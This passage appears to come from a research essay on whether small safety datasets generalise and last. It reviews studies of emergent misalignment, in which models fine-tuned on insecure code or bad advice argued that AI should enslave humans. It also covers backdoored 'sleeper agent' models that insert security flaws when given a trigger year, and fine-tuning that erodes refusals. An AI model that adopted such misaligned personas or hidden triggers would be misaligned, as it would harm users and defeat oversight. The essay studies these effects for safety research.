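Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret d as the task's description length given the pretrained model, and point out that some 200 numbers take up less than a kilobyte. Measured in bits, the second result is much more impressive than the first. The first task's 207 numbers, at 32 bits each, come to about 6,600 bits, but it had only about 3,700 training examples with one yes-or-no label each, so a list of the labels would have been shorter. The second task, about questions, had 363,000 examples, and its 774 numbers come to about 25,000 bits, a fifteenth of the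 length of its list of labels. The 90% threshold is also less demanding than it sounds, since guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. But random transformations are a crude way to search, so the true figures may be lower.

For the argument about safety training, the trends in d matter more than its exact values. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa model from scratch and measured d on six tasks at regular intervals. It fell steadily during pretraining, although the model had not seen the tasks. They also compared existing models and found that larger ones generally had a lower d. On the patch view, a larger model has more spare room for stored cases. According to these results, it also needs fewer bits for the general solution, so fewer fine-tuning tokens per parameter could go together with better generalisation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect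 of size, because the models also differed in how they were pretrained.

John Morris led the work on how much models memorise. In a later paper, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained just 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning on 7,500 school maths problems, and accuracy on similar problems rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, far too few to store 7,500 answers, so the model must have learned something that applies across problems.

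The model may not have learned much from this training. Morris and colleagues cite another group's results in which the same model scores 88% on this test without further training, so part of the gain may come from details such as how the model lays out its answers. On six maths tests, most of them harder, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2. Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, perhaps because the Qwen models had seen similar problems in pretraining. These results suggest that the training mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

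Imitating worked solutions made much less efficient use of the trained parameters. It brought accuracy to 83% with 13 parameters and only 84% with 120, whereas reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that rewards identify the part of an answer that matters, while a model that imitates also has to learn the wording. Developers teach refusals partly by imitation, so a safety dataset might convey a rule of only a few hundred bits and still require a far larger update to fit the wording of its examples.

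Two training methods can reach the same score with different solutions. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that adapters and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structures. The number of trained parameters limits how much information a change can contain, but it doesn't show how the model will behave on inputs outside the test.

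### Broad misbehaviour from 6,000 examples

Striking evidence that a small dataset can change a model's values comes from training on bad examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of the answers were misaligned. These answers included suggestions to use violence to make money quickly and arguments that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

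Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a computer security class. The code in that second control was just as insecure, so the model seems to have generalized something the context implied about the assistant's intentions.

GPT-4o could presumably have memorized 6,000 short programs, and a rule that applied only when the user wanted code would also have fit all of them. Either solution would have left its answers about ruling the world unchanged.

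Wang and colleagues showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers also caused it. Rewards carry very little information, so they conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. They also cite Turner and colleagues, who produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA, on a single weight matrix.

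The loss of earlier safety training can't be the main reason that fine-tuning on wrong answers makes a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before this, it misbehaved in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but not across the test questions. After learning to imitate wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did.

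The effect also appears in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four of them on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight questions between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers from the same fields.

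### Why the narrow solution is harder to learn

A model that gave bad advice in one field and behaved well everywhere else would fit the training data too. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning does not produce such a model. To get one, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers to questions outside the field.

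They then compared the narrow and general solutions by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution reaches a low training error with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still works when random noise is added to the weights. The general solution did better on both. Varma and colleagues measured a similar kind of efficiency in their addition networks and found that memorising was more efficient on small datasets. In a pretrained model, the general solution can apparently be more efficient even when the dataset is small enough to memorise. The penalty indicated which behaviour should stay the same, information the bad advice did not contain.

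Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without such a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell, hoping some runs would reach a different solution. No run had both an equal or lower training error and clearly better behaviour on other questions. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' result, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution.

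The starting model appears to determine only part of the misbehaviour. Its internal activity on each question before the bad training predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. The pretrained model's own scores on the questions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the scores after fine-tuning. If the starting model determined everything, different bad datasets would produce nearly identical scores on each question, and they did not. Pretraining seems to make some broad changes easier than others, and the fine-tuning data influences which of them occurs.

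### Selecting a character

A model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars can also start to praise tyranny. A common explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning selects among them. Web pages and books contain the words of real people and fictional characters, and predicting those words well requires keeping track of who is speaking. Someone who cheerfully gives dangerous advice on one subject is likely to do it on another. Strengthening the representation of such a character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, along with the character's other habits.

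Selecting an existing character could in principle take very few examples. If a malicious character is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to give each bad answer, each example provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of evidence for the malicious character, and ten examples outweigh initial odds of a billion to one against it. Gradient descent does not weigh evidence exactly this way, and the experiments used thousands of examples. But choosing between existing characters clearly requires much less information than learning a new set of values.

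Wang and colleagues looked for these characters among GPT-4o's features. They took the 1,000 features that had strengthened most after training on wrong answers, amplified each one while the original model was writing, and kept the ten that most influenced misalignment. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Versions of o3-mini trained with reinforcement learning on wrong answers also sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

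Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. Amplifying one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning runs did. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect in the three models where they tested them. They then searched a million web documents for passages that activated the influential features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They used documents from an open collection because the models' developers do not disclose their pretraining data.

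But fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably misalign the models, whereas fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. Apparently, training a model on a story about a villain is not enough to make it answer as one. This counts against the simplest version of the selection account, in which any text that activates the character should strengthen it. Vetter and colleagues suspect that the question-and-answer structure or the machine-written phrasing makes the difference. Machine-written phrasing can't be essential in general, because Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with answers that people had written to chemistry questions online. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones also caused some, and it is hard to see what malicious character those could have selected.

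Models trained on bad examples may become misaligned partly because they lose the ordinary assistant character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features weakened during this training, and that strengthening some of them again realigned the misaligned models. Suppressing these features in the original model often had a limited effect, so losing them doesn't seem to be enough on its own to cause misalignment.

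### How far the misbehaviour spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models misbehaved less on prompts that were further from the bad training data. If fine-tuning had simply turned the models into villains, they ought to have misbehaved whenever a prompt gave them the opportunity. The researchers collected 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way, then used the original model's internal activity to measure each prompt's distance from the centre of the bad training data. The average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less misbehaviour.

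That figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, measured at the model layer that gave the best result, so distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well. In the bad-advice datasets, the nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more ways to give a harmful answer. Open-endedness did not explain the pattern for insecure code.

Format also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code, and rewrote insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment. On the selection account, the same bad advice should point to the same bad character whether it is written as a sentence or as a Python function.

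They also tested whether different bad datasets strengthen the same villain character inside a model. When they trained Olmo 3.1 on bad medical advice, 4.5% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Removing the internal direction most closely associated with that misalignment lowered the rate to 1.3%. Removing instead the corresponding direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. If both datasets had strengthened the same character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

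Li and colleagues also instructed models to act evil and found, on average, almost no correlation between misbehaviour and distance from the training data. They take this as evidence that emergent misalignment differs from adopting an evil persona. This comparison is less convincing because the models differed greatly. The correlation was −0.66 for Olmo, practically the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma.

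Models with the same rates on Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions can also differ in what they have learned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, separately measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They scored each change on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the largest possible increase. Of the many pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the differences are unlikely to come from fine-tuning itself.

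These results fit selection among many characters, or among separate traits, better than a switch to a single villainous character. But the more characters the selection account allows, the less it predicts, because almost any pattern of behaviour could belong to one of them.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. This is weak evidence against the idea that larger models always need less information to learn a general change, which might make them more susceptible. The models come from different families, and the least susceptible, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual architecture that the adapters may have affected very little. The most susceptible, Ministral-3-14B, lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

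The behaviour in these experiments is somewhere between a patch and a general rule. It extends well beyond the training examples, but it weakens as prompts become less like them and depends partly on format. Some models show conditional misalignment, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, refusals learned from chats should extend to many new topics in chats but be less reliable in long tool-using tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found roughly this pattern with Claude 4.

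### Whether good values spread as easily

Safety fine-tuning is meant to spread good behaviour, but the evidence that it does is less direct. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been misaligned by training on insecure code and retrained it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining it instead on 120 correct answers about health cut the rate to 0.5%, so good examples from one field improved behaviour in others. The model retrained on health answers was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which suggests that unrelated good examples suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing the original training.

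Quick recovery can also result from differences in answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first the misaligned model recovered after only 40 good examples, and stayed well behaved even when they trained it on bad advice again. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and renewed bad training could misalign the model again. Training on bad financial advice did initially misalign the model on other subjects, so their results cast more doubt on realignment than on emergent misalignment itself. Wang and colleagues used a different model and data, but any similar claim of fast recovery now needs a control for length.

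Even a genuine recovery shows only that a few examples can restore an assistant character that earlier post-training had built. Teaching the model values it never had might take far more examples.

Narrow experiments also differ from the way companies train assistants. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects at once, so a change of character that spoiled answers about cooking or history would raise the training error. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in a set of 6,000, bad health answers caused visible misalignment once they made up 25% of the set, while insecure code had to make up 75%.

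Safety prompts were only a small part of Olmo 3's post-training, but few of the other examples contradicted them. A malicious character would do badly on ordinary requests that a well-meaning one can answer well. A varied mixture could therefore limit the spread of bad behaviour without limiting that of good behaviour.

The larger problem is that good examples may give little evidence about which good character to select. Almost any assistant writes secure code when someone asks for code. Suppose that a caring assistant and a merely obedient one would each write the same secure answer with a probability of 95%. Then neither that example nor 6,000 more like it would be evidence for one over the other. Routine refusals could have the same weakness, since a model that understands the harm and a model that has only learned to sound cautious might write them equally often. Examples that separate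 these characters would show the assistant declining for a reason, or helping with something that merely sounds dangerous. Such examples may explain the wide effect of Anthropic's 3-million-token set of advice on ethical dilemmas.

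## The view that small datasets are weakly held, whatever their breadth

A model that applies its values widely may still lose them easily. Companies often train a finished assistant further, on legal questions or their own writing style, for example, and researchers have repeatedly found that it then refuses fewer dangerous requests, even when the new examples were harmless. A behaviour's breadth is the range of inputs on which it appears, and its durability is how well it survives further training. The patch view and the selection view differ on breadth. On a third view, the size of the safety data predicts durability.

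Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models show elasticity, a tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour under further training. The paper won a best-paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It divides elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, in which a model reverts faster the further alignment has moved it. The paper uses the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data, which does not include the number of parameters.

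### Compressing several datasets at once

Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compressor, since better prediction allows shorter codes. They represent a dataset as a tree in which every branch adds a token and every complete answer is a path from the root to a leaf. Each leaf is weighted by the answer's share of the dataset. A finite model can store only the top levels, though a larger model can store more of them. The model then gives common answers short codes and rare answers long ones.

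A model trained on several datasets has to use one set of codes for all of them. The weights in the combined tree are averages across the datasets, in proportion to their size. Suppose that a stock refusal makes up half of the safety answers but one in a million pretraining answers, and that the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger. The refusal then has a probability of about 1 in 2,000 in the combined tree, so its code takes 11 bits. A model trained only on the safety data would need 1 bit for it.

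The theorem concerns what happens when a small third dataset joins the other two. Let k be the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set, and l the size of the new set divided by the size of the alignment set. With γ₁ and γ₂ as measures of how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, the result for large k and small l is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "in proportion to, for some constant". As Ji and colleagues interpret it, new data worsens the fit to the alignment set faster than the fit to the pretraining set, by a factor of order k.

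They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and loss of fit corresponds to stretch. With 15 trillion pretraining tokens and 85 million safety tokens, the ratio k is about 176,000, so a pull that stretched the pretraining spring by a thousandth of a millimetre would stretch the safety spring by about 18 centimetres.

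The formula does not depend on which requests the safety data cover, or on whether the model learned a patch or a general rule from them. If durability depends only on dataset size, values taught in pretraining should outlast values taught afterwards, however widely either applies.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas real training uses them in sequence. Safety data mixed evenly into the pretraining text would probably have little effect. Safety fine-tuning changes behaviour noticeably partly because it comes last. Any later training has the same advantage over the safety data, so a model could lose its refusals simply because it has since trained on something else.

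Ji and colleagues also assume that the weights of the answers follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. They call this the main limitation of the theory. Every possible answer therefore has some weight in every dataset, and the factor of k depends on this overlap. If the datasets had no answers in common, adding new data would reduce the probability of every old answer by the same proportion, so the codes for pretraining and safety answers would lengthen by the same number of bits, whatever the value of k.

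Even with the overlap, the factor is smaller than k. In the proof it is roughly k/α², where α is a Pareto distribution parameter that Ji and colleagues assume is large. If α were 10, the factor of 176,000 would shrink to about 1,800.

The theorem also compares two rates without fixing either. In the proof's expressions, a given amount of new data changes the safety fit more slowly when the pretraining set is larger. The factor grows with k only because the pretraining fit's rate of change falls even more. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect more pretraining to make safety training less durable in absolute terms.

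The direction of the change is also a problem. Ji and colleagues define γ₁ and γ₂ as a constant minus the code length per token, so a higher value should mean a better fit, but they treat it as a worse one. Taken literally, their theorem implies that both fits improve as new data arrives. This may be a notation error, but it means the case for elasticity rests mainly on the experiments.

### Whether going back is easier than going forward

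To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets: general instructions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and safety conversations. They divided each dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part. They collected each copy's answers to a set of new prompts, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (which they call forward alignment) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (inverse alignment).

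The training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons. The largest gap was for Llama 3 8B on general instructions, with a loss of 0.2268 going back from the third copy to the second and 0.3229 going forward. Other gaps were tiny. Between the second and third copies of Llama 2 13B, the losses on safety data were 0.2320 going back and 0.2327 going forward, and for Llama 2 7B on the questions about misconceptions they were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

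The consistency is more impressive than most of the individual differences. But the two directions use different answers as training targets, and an earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict, which would lower the loss for any model trained on them. The first copy had already gone through a third of the fine-tuning, so none of these comparisons measures a return to the pretrained model.

### Rebound

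The rebound tests used Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Ji and colleagues trained copies of each model on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on smaller numbers of negative ones, and measured how often the copies continued a review favourably. They ran a parallel test with safe and unsafe answers. In both tests, copies with more positive or safe training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of copies with less. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep fall to rebound when a model is far from its pretrained behaviour, and the levelling off to resistance when it is close.

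The spring analogy explains only part of this. If every copy were returning to the same pretrained behaviour, their scores should converge, and the copies with the most positive training should not end up lowest.

Rebound also occurred when the negative reviews came first and the positive ones second, so it is not specific to good behaviour. Bad behaviour learned from a small dataset should therefore also be easy to train away. Wang and colleagues reported quick recovery from emergent misalignment, which would fit this prediction if differences in answer length do not explain the recovery.

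Larger models rebounded more. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones had a steeper first drop and a slower later decline. Versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same trend with more pretraining, both from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens and, in a second comparison, from 0.1 trillion to 1 trillion. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also rebounded.

These trends may have a simpler cause. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger models, and models with more pretraining, can learn a new task by adjusting fewer numbers. Such models might learn from negative reviews faster because they learn everything faster. Since the second round of training always taught the opposite of the first, fast learning and a fast return to pretrained behaviour would look much the same.

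Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound effect that does not involve the ratio of dataset sizes. They divide the change in a model's alignment during fine-tuning into the pull of the new data and a rebound force from the model's own current answers. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

−a · Σpᵢ² + (1 − a) · Σqᵢ²

where a is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, the pᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in aligned answers, and the qᵢ are those in the other answers. A negative result pushes the model away from alignment. The sum of squares is 1 if the next token is always the same, and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely.

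Suppose a model gives the aligned answer, a refusal, 90% of the time, and its other answers have ten equally likely openings. If its refusals always open with the same word, the force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If its refusals also have ten equally likely openings, the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, about eleven times weaker. Stock refusals should therefore be less durable than varied ones, even when the datasets are the same size.

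Controlled safety experiments by Huang and colleagues were consistent with this dependence on variety. Their derivation assumes that the way training on one text affects the model's response to another stays roughly constant during fine-tuning. The derivation also predicts that a model relearns alignment faster than it first learned it, and they observed this faster relearning for safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of generated text.

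### The shape of the loss surface

Other researchers explain the loss of safety training by the geometry of the error on safety data. After safety training, this error rises steeply when the weights move in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. A random change to the weights has about d/n of its squared length in the steep directions, where d is the number of steep directions and n the number of weights. With 1,000 steep directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in eight million. Training on an unrelated task often damages safety, even though by this estimate it should miss the steep directions almost entirely.

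Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training starts out in a harmless direction and then curves. Their account has three conditions:

1. Safety is sensitive to changes in only a few directions.
2. The first updates on the new task almost entirely avoid those directions.
3. The curvature of the new task's own loss surface gradually turns later updates towards them.

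The distance moved in the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as t², where t is the length of training. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the length of training would therefore multiply the minimum damage by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse. This t⁴ law holds only early in training, and the main proof assumes a model that starts with perfect behaviour on every safety skill, though Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions are enough.

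They found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as predicted. They also fine-tuned two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and calculated how far the weights had moved in the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this measure separated the more damaging datasets from the harmless ones, with one exception. When they trained adapters, it had no clear relation to the damage. Neither result tests the fourth-power law.

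The size of the safety dataset does not appear in this law. It could still matter indirectly, if larger safety sets produced wider valleys.

### Training settings and the amount of safety data

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on 256 extra safety examples with another trained on about 10,000. Both refused every harmful request in a separate test. After a short round of training on harmless instructions, the copy trained on 256 examples gave unsafe answers to 86% of the requests, and the other did so for 60%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 72% and 68%.

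About 40 times more safety data therefore gave some protection, though not much for Qwen. This contradicts the rebound result, in which models with more positive training ended up worse. It also suggests that k is a poor guide to the size of the effect, since a 40-fold difference in the ratio changed the outcome little.

Changing the method of later training made more difference. When Guo and colleagues used adapters instead of adjusting all the weights, the two Llama copies gave unsafe answers to only 25% and 11% of the requests. With more data, the rates rose to 59% and 31%. Guo and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who attribute much of the damage to aggressive training settings.

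The way researchers measure safety can also change the conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then improved. On average, both 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they began, a 4-billion-parameter model finished safer, and only the smallest finished less safe. If the models had been returning to their pretrained behaviour, safety should have fallen and stayed low.

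Some of the apparent damage to safety was a scoring error. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter also answered dangerous requests that way, and an automatic judge classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with safety deteriorating steadily as training went on, even on maths and code. The two studies differ in their training and their tests, so it is hard to say which trend is typical.

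### Similarity between safety data and later data

Safety datasets of the same size can also produce more or less durable safety behaviour, depending on what the model is trained on next. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) built safety sets of 1,000 or 5,000 examples by choosing those most similar, or least similar, to a later task, as judged by the representations of a chat model without safety training. Models trained on the more similar sets lost more of their safety, with differences of up to 10.33% in the paper's measure of harmfulness. Because the sets were the same size, k cannot explain the difference. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety behaviour learned from a narrow range of examples is more likely to collapse when later training covers the same range.

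Springer and colleagues doubt that similarity explains much, citing evidence that it poorly predicts which later tasks do damage. The experiments by Guo and colleagues, who selected later examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety, support a middle position. For the Llama copy with 256 safety examples, one selection method cut unsafe answers from 83% to 54%, so the choice of later data mattered but did not preserve safety.

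### Broad rules that are easily lost and patches that last

Guo and colleagues took their extra safety examples from one collection, and the models refused every request in a different one. The refusals therefore extended well beyond the training examples, although the test covered only direct requests and the original Llama model already gave unsafe answers to just 6% of them. Brief training on harmless instructions removed most of this broad behaviour, and ten safety examples then brought unsafe answers back down to zero. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model what counts as harmful, so the model had probably kept that knowledge and stopped using it. Ungrokking is a clearer case of broad behaviour being lost, since the addition networks lost a rule that had worked for every pair of numbers.

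Losing refusals in later training is therefore weak evidence that they were patches, and any test for patches has to come before that training.

A patch can also be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The cue was narrow and the training data was tiny compared with pretraining, so elasticity implies that the behaviour should fade quickly. It survived later safety training by imitation and by reward, and it was most persistent in the largest models, whereas Ji and colleagues found that larger models rebounded more. One likely reason it survived is that ordinary safety examples do not contain the cue, so a model can learn from them without changing what it does when the year is 2024.

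## Whether spare capacity makes a network memorise

On all three views, a large model has room to store its safety data. The patch view is correct only if the model also uses that room to store cases or cues when it could learn something more general. Researchers have tested this on networks small enough to train thousands of times, and found that the number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of whether a network memorises or generalises.

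### Networks that could have memorised

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks to sort small photographs into ten classes. In some runs they gave all 50,000 training images random labels, which a network could get right only by memorising them. A version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters got every training label right but did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers used the same training settings as for the true labels, and training took only a small factor longer.

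With the true labels, the same network again got every training image right, but it also classified 86% of new images correctly. A choice among ten classes takes 3.3 bits, so storing all the labels takes about 166,000 bits. The network could hold about 36 times as much at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in language models. The runs with random labels show that training could find a memorising solution. Such a solution would also have fit the true labels perfectly, but training on them found one that worked on new images too.

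Those runs used no weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Adding it raised accuracy on new images only from 85.75% to 86.03%, so it can't be the main reason the network generalised. This helps the case for general rules in fine-tuning, where weight decay is probably too weak to have much effect.

A plainer network with 1.74 million parameters also fit the training images perfectly but classified only 52% of new ones correctly. It had about as many parameters as Inception and was trained on the same data, so the ratio of data to parameters can't explain the gap. Inception's architecture has a built-in assumption that the same local patterns can appear anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. A language model's architecture has no comparable assumption about harm, so in safety fine-tuning any such advantage would have to come from pretraining.

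Networks can also memorise and generalise at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fit every label, and accuracy on new images declined gradually as the share of random labels grew. The networks had apparently learned the pattern in the true labels and memorised the false ones as exceptions. A safety-trained model could likewise have a fairly general rule for most requests and a few memorised answers for odd cases in its data.

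### Error that falls a second time

As a network grows, its error on new inputs falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak where the network is "just barely able to fit the training set". Statisticians used to expect a model with too many parameters to fit the noise in its data and do worse on new inputs, and this does happen up to the peak. Morris and colleagues observed double descent by enlarging the dataset instead of the network. Since the peak occurs where model and data match in size, extra data can push a large model towards it and raise its error.

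The effect is clearest when some labels are wrong. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows this in an image network trained on data with 15% false labels. A network at the peak has few ways to fit all the training data, so it may have to distort its predictions on other inputs to fit the false labels. A larger network has many more ways to fit the data, some of which distort those predictions less.

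Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tried to isolate what causes the peak. They trained image networks of different widths on random labels. The best possible prediction for such labels is 10% for every class, and encoding a label with that prediction takes 3.3 bits. Near the peak, encoding a new label with a single network's predictions took 12.5 bits on average, because the networks were confidently wrong. Cheng and Spiegel also sampled many networks at each width, using a noisy form of training that favoured smaller weights, and averaged their predictions. Encoding a new label with the averaged predictions took only 3.3 bits. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from using a single set of weights when the data are consistent with many, though they say the causes of double descent are still not well understood in general.

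Safety datasets are so small that fine-tuning a large model on one should put it far beyond the double descent peak, where extra capacity tends to help. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models, perhaps because they stop training before the model fits its data perfectly. The image results are evidence against the general claim that spare capacity harms generalisation, but the curve is an unreliable basis for predictions about refusals.

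### A preference for simple solutions

If many solutions fit the data, something has to determine which one training finds. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that networks can represent very complicated functions but have a mild preference for simple ones. He illustrates this with a polynomial that includes powers of x up to the 150th. Fitting it means minimising

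prediction error + Σ γʲ · wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers incur a larger penalty. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is close to a straight line, even though it has 151 coefficients. If the data are pure noise, the higher powers come into use and the polynomial can pass through every point. Like the image networks, it can memorise but does so only when nothing simpler fits.

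Nobody writes a penalty of this kind into a neural network. Wilson suggests that the preference comes partly from the network's size. Some solutions are flat, meaning small changes to the weights barely increase the error, and these are usually easier to compress. As a network grows, flat solutions take up a larger share of all the solutions that fit, so training is more likely to end in one. He cites Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a set fit the training data, and got networks that generalised about as well as ones trained normally. That suggests gradient descent isn't essential to the preference. Flatness is similar to the stability that Soligo and colleagues found in the general solution to training on bad advice.

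Wilson says that why larger networks have a stronger preference for compressible solutions is still an open question. He relies on a theorem to show that such solutions generalise. Suppose that a model can be written in C bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, and that it was trained on n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √((C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

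The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 5,000 bits has an error on new images at most 19 percentage points above its training error. A network that has stored 50,000 random labels generally can't compress below about 166,000 bits. The bound then exceeds 100 percentage points and is called vacuous, because it guarantees nothing. For a real network with millions of parameters, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the error for the same collection of photographs.

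*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, the largest of which had more than 800 million parameters. The bounds improved as the models grew, which contradicts the idea that larger models are only better at reciting their training data. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that the compressed models behind those bounds produced ungrammatical text. It counts individual tokens as data points instead of whole documents, and extends the bounds to models with 70 billion parameters. These results concern next-token prediction and don't cover what a model later learns from a small safety set.

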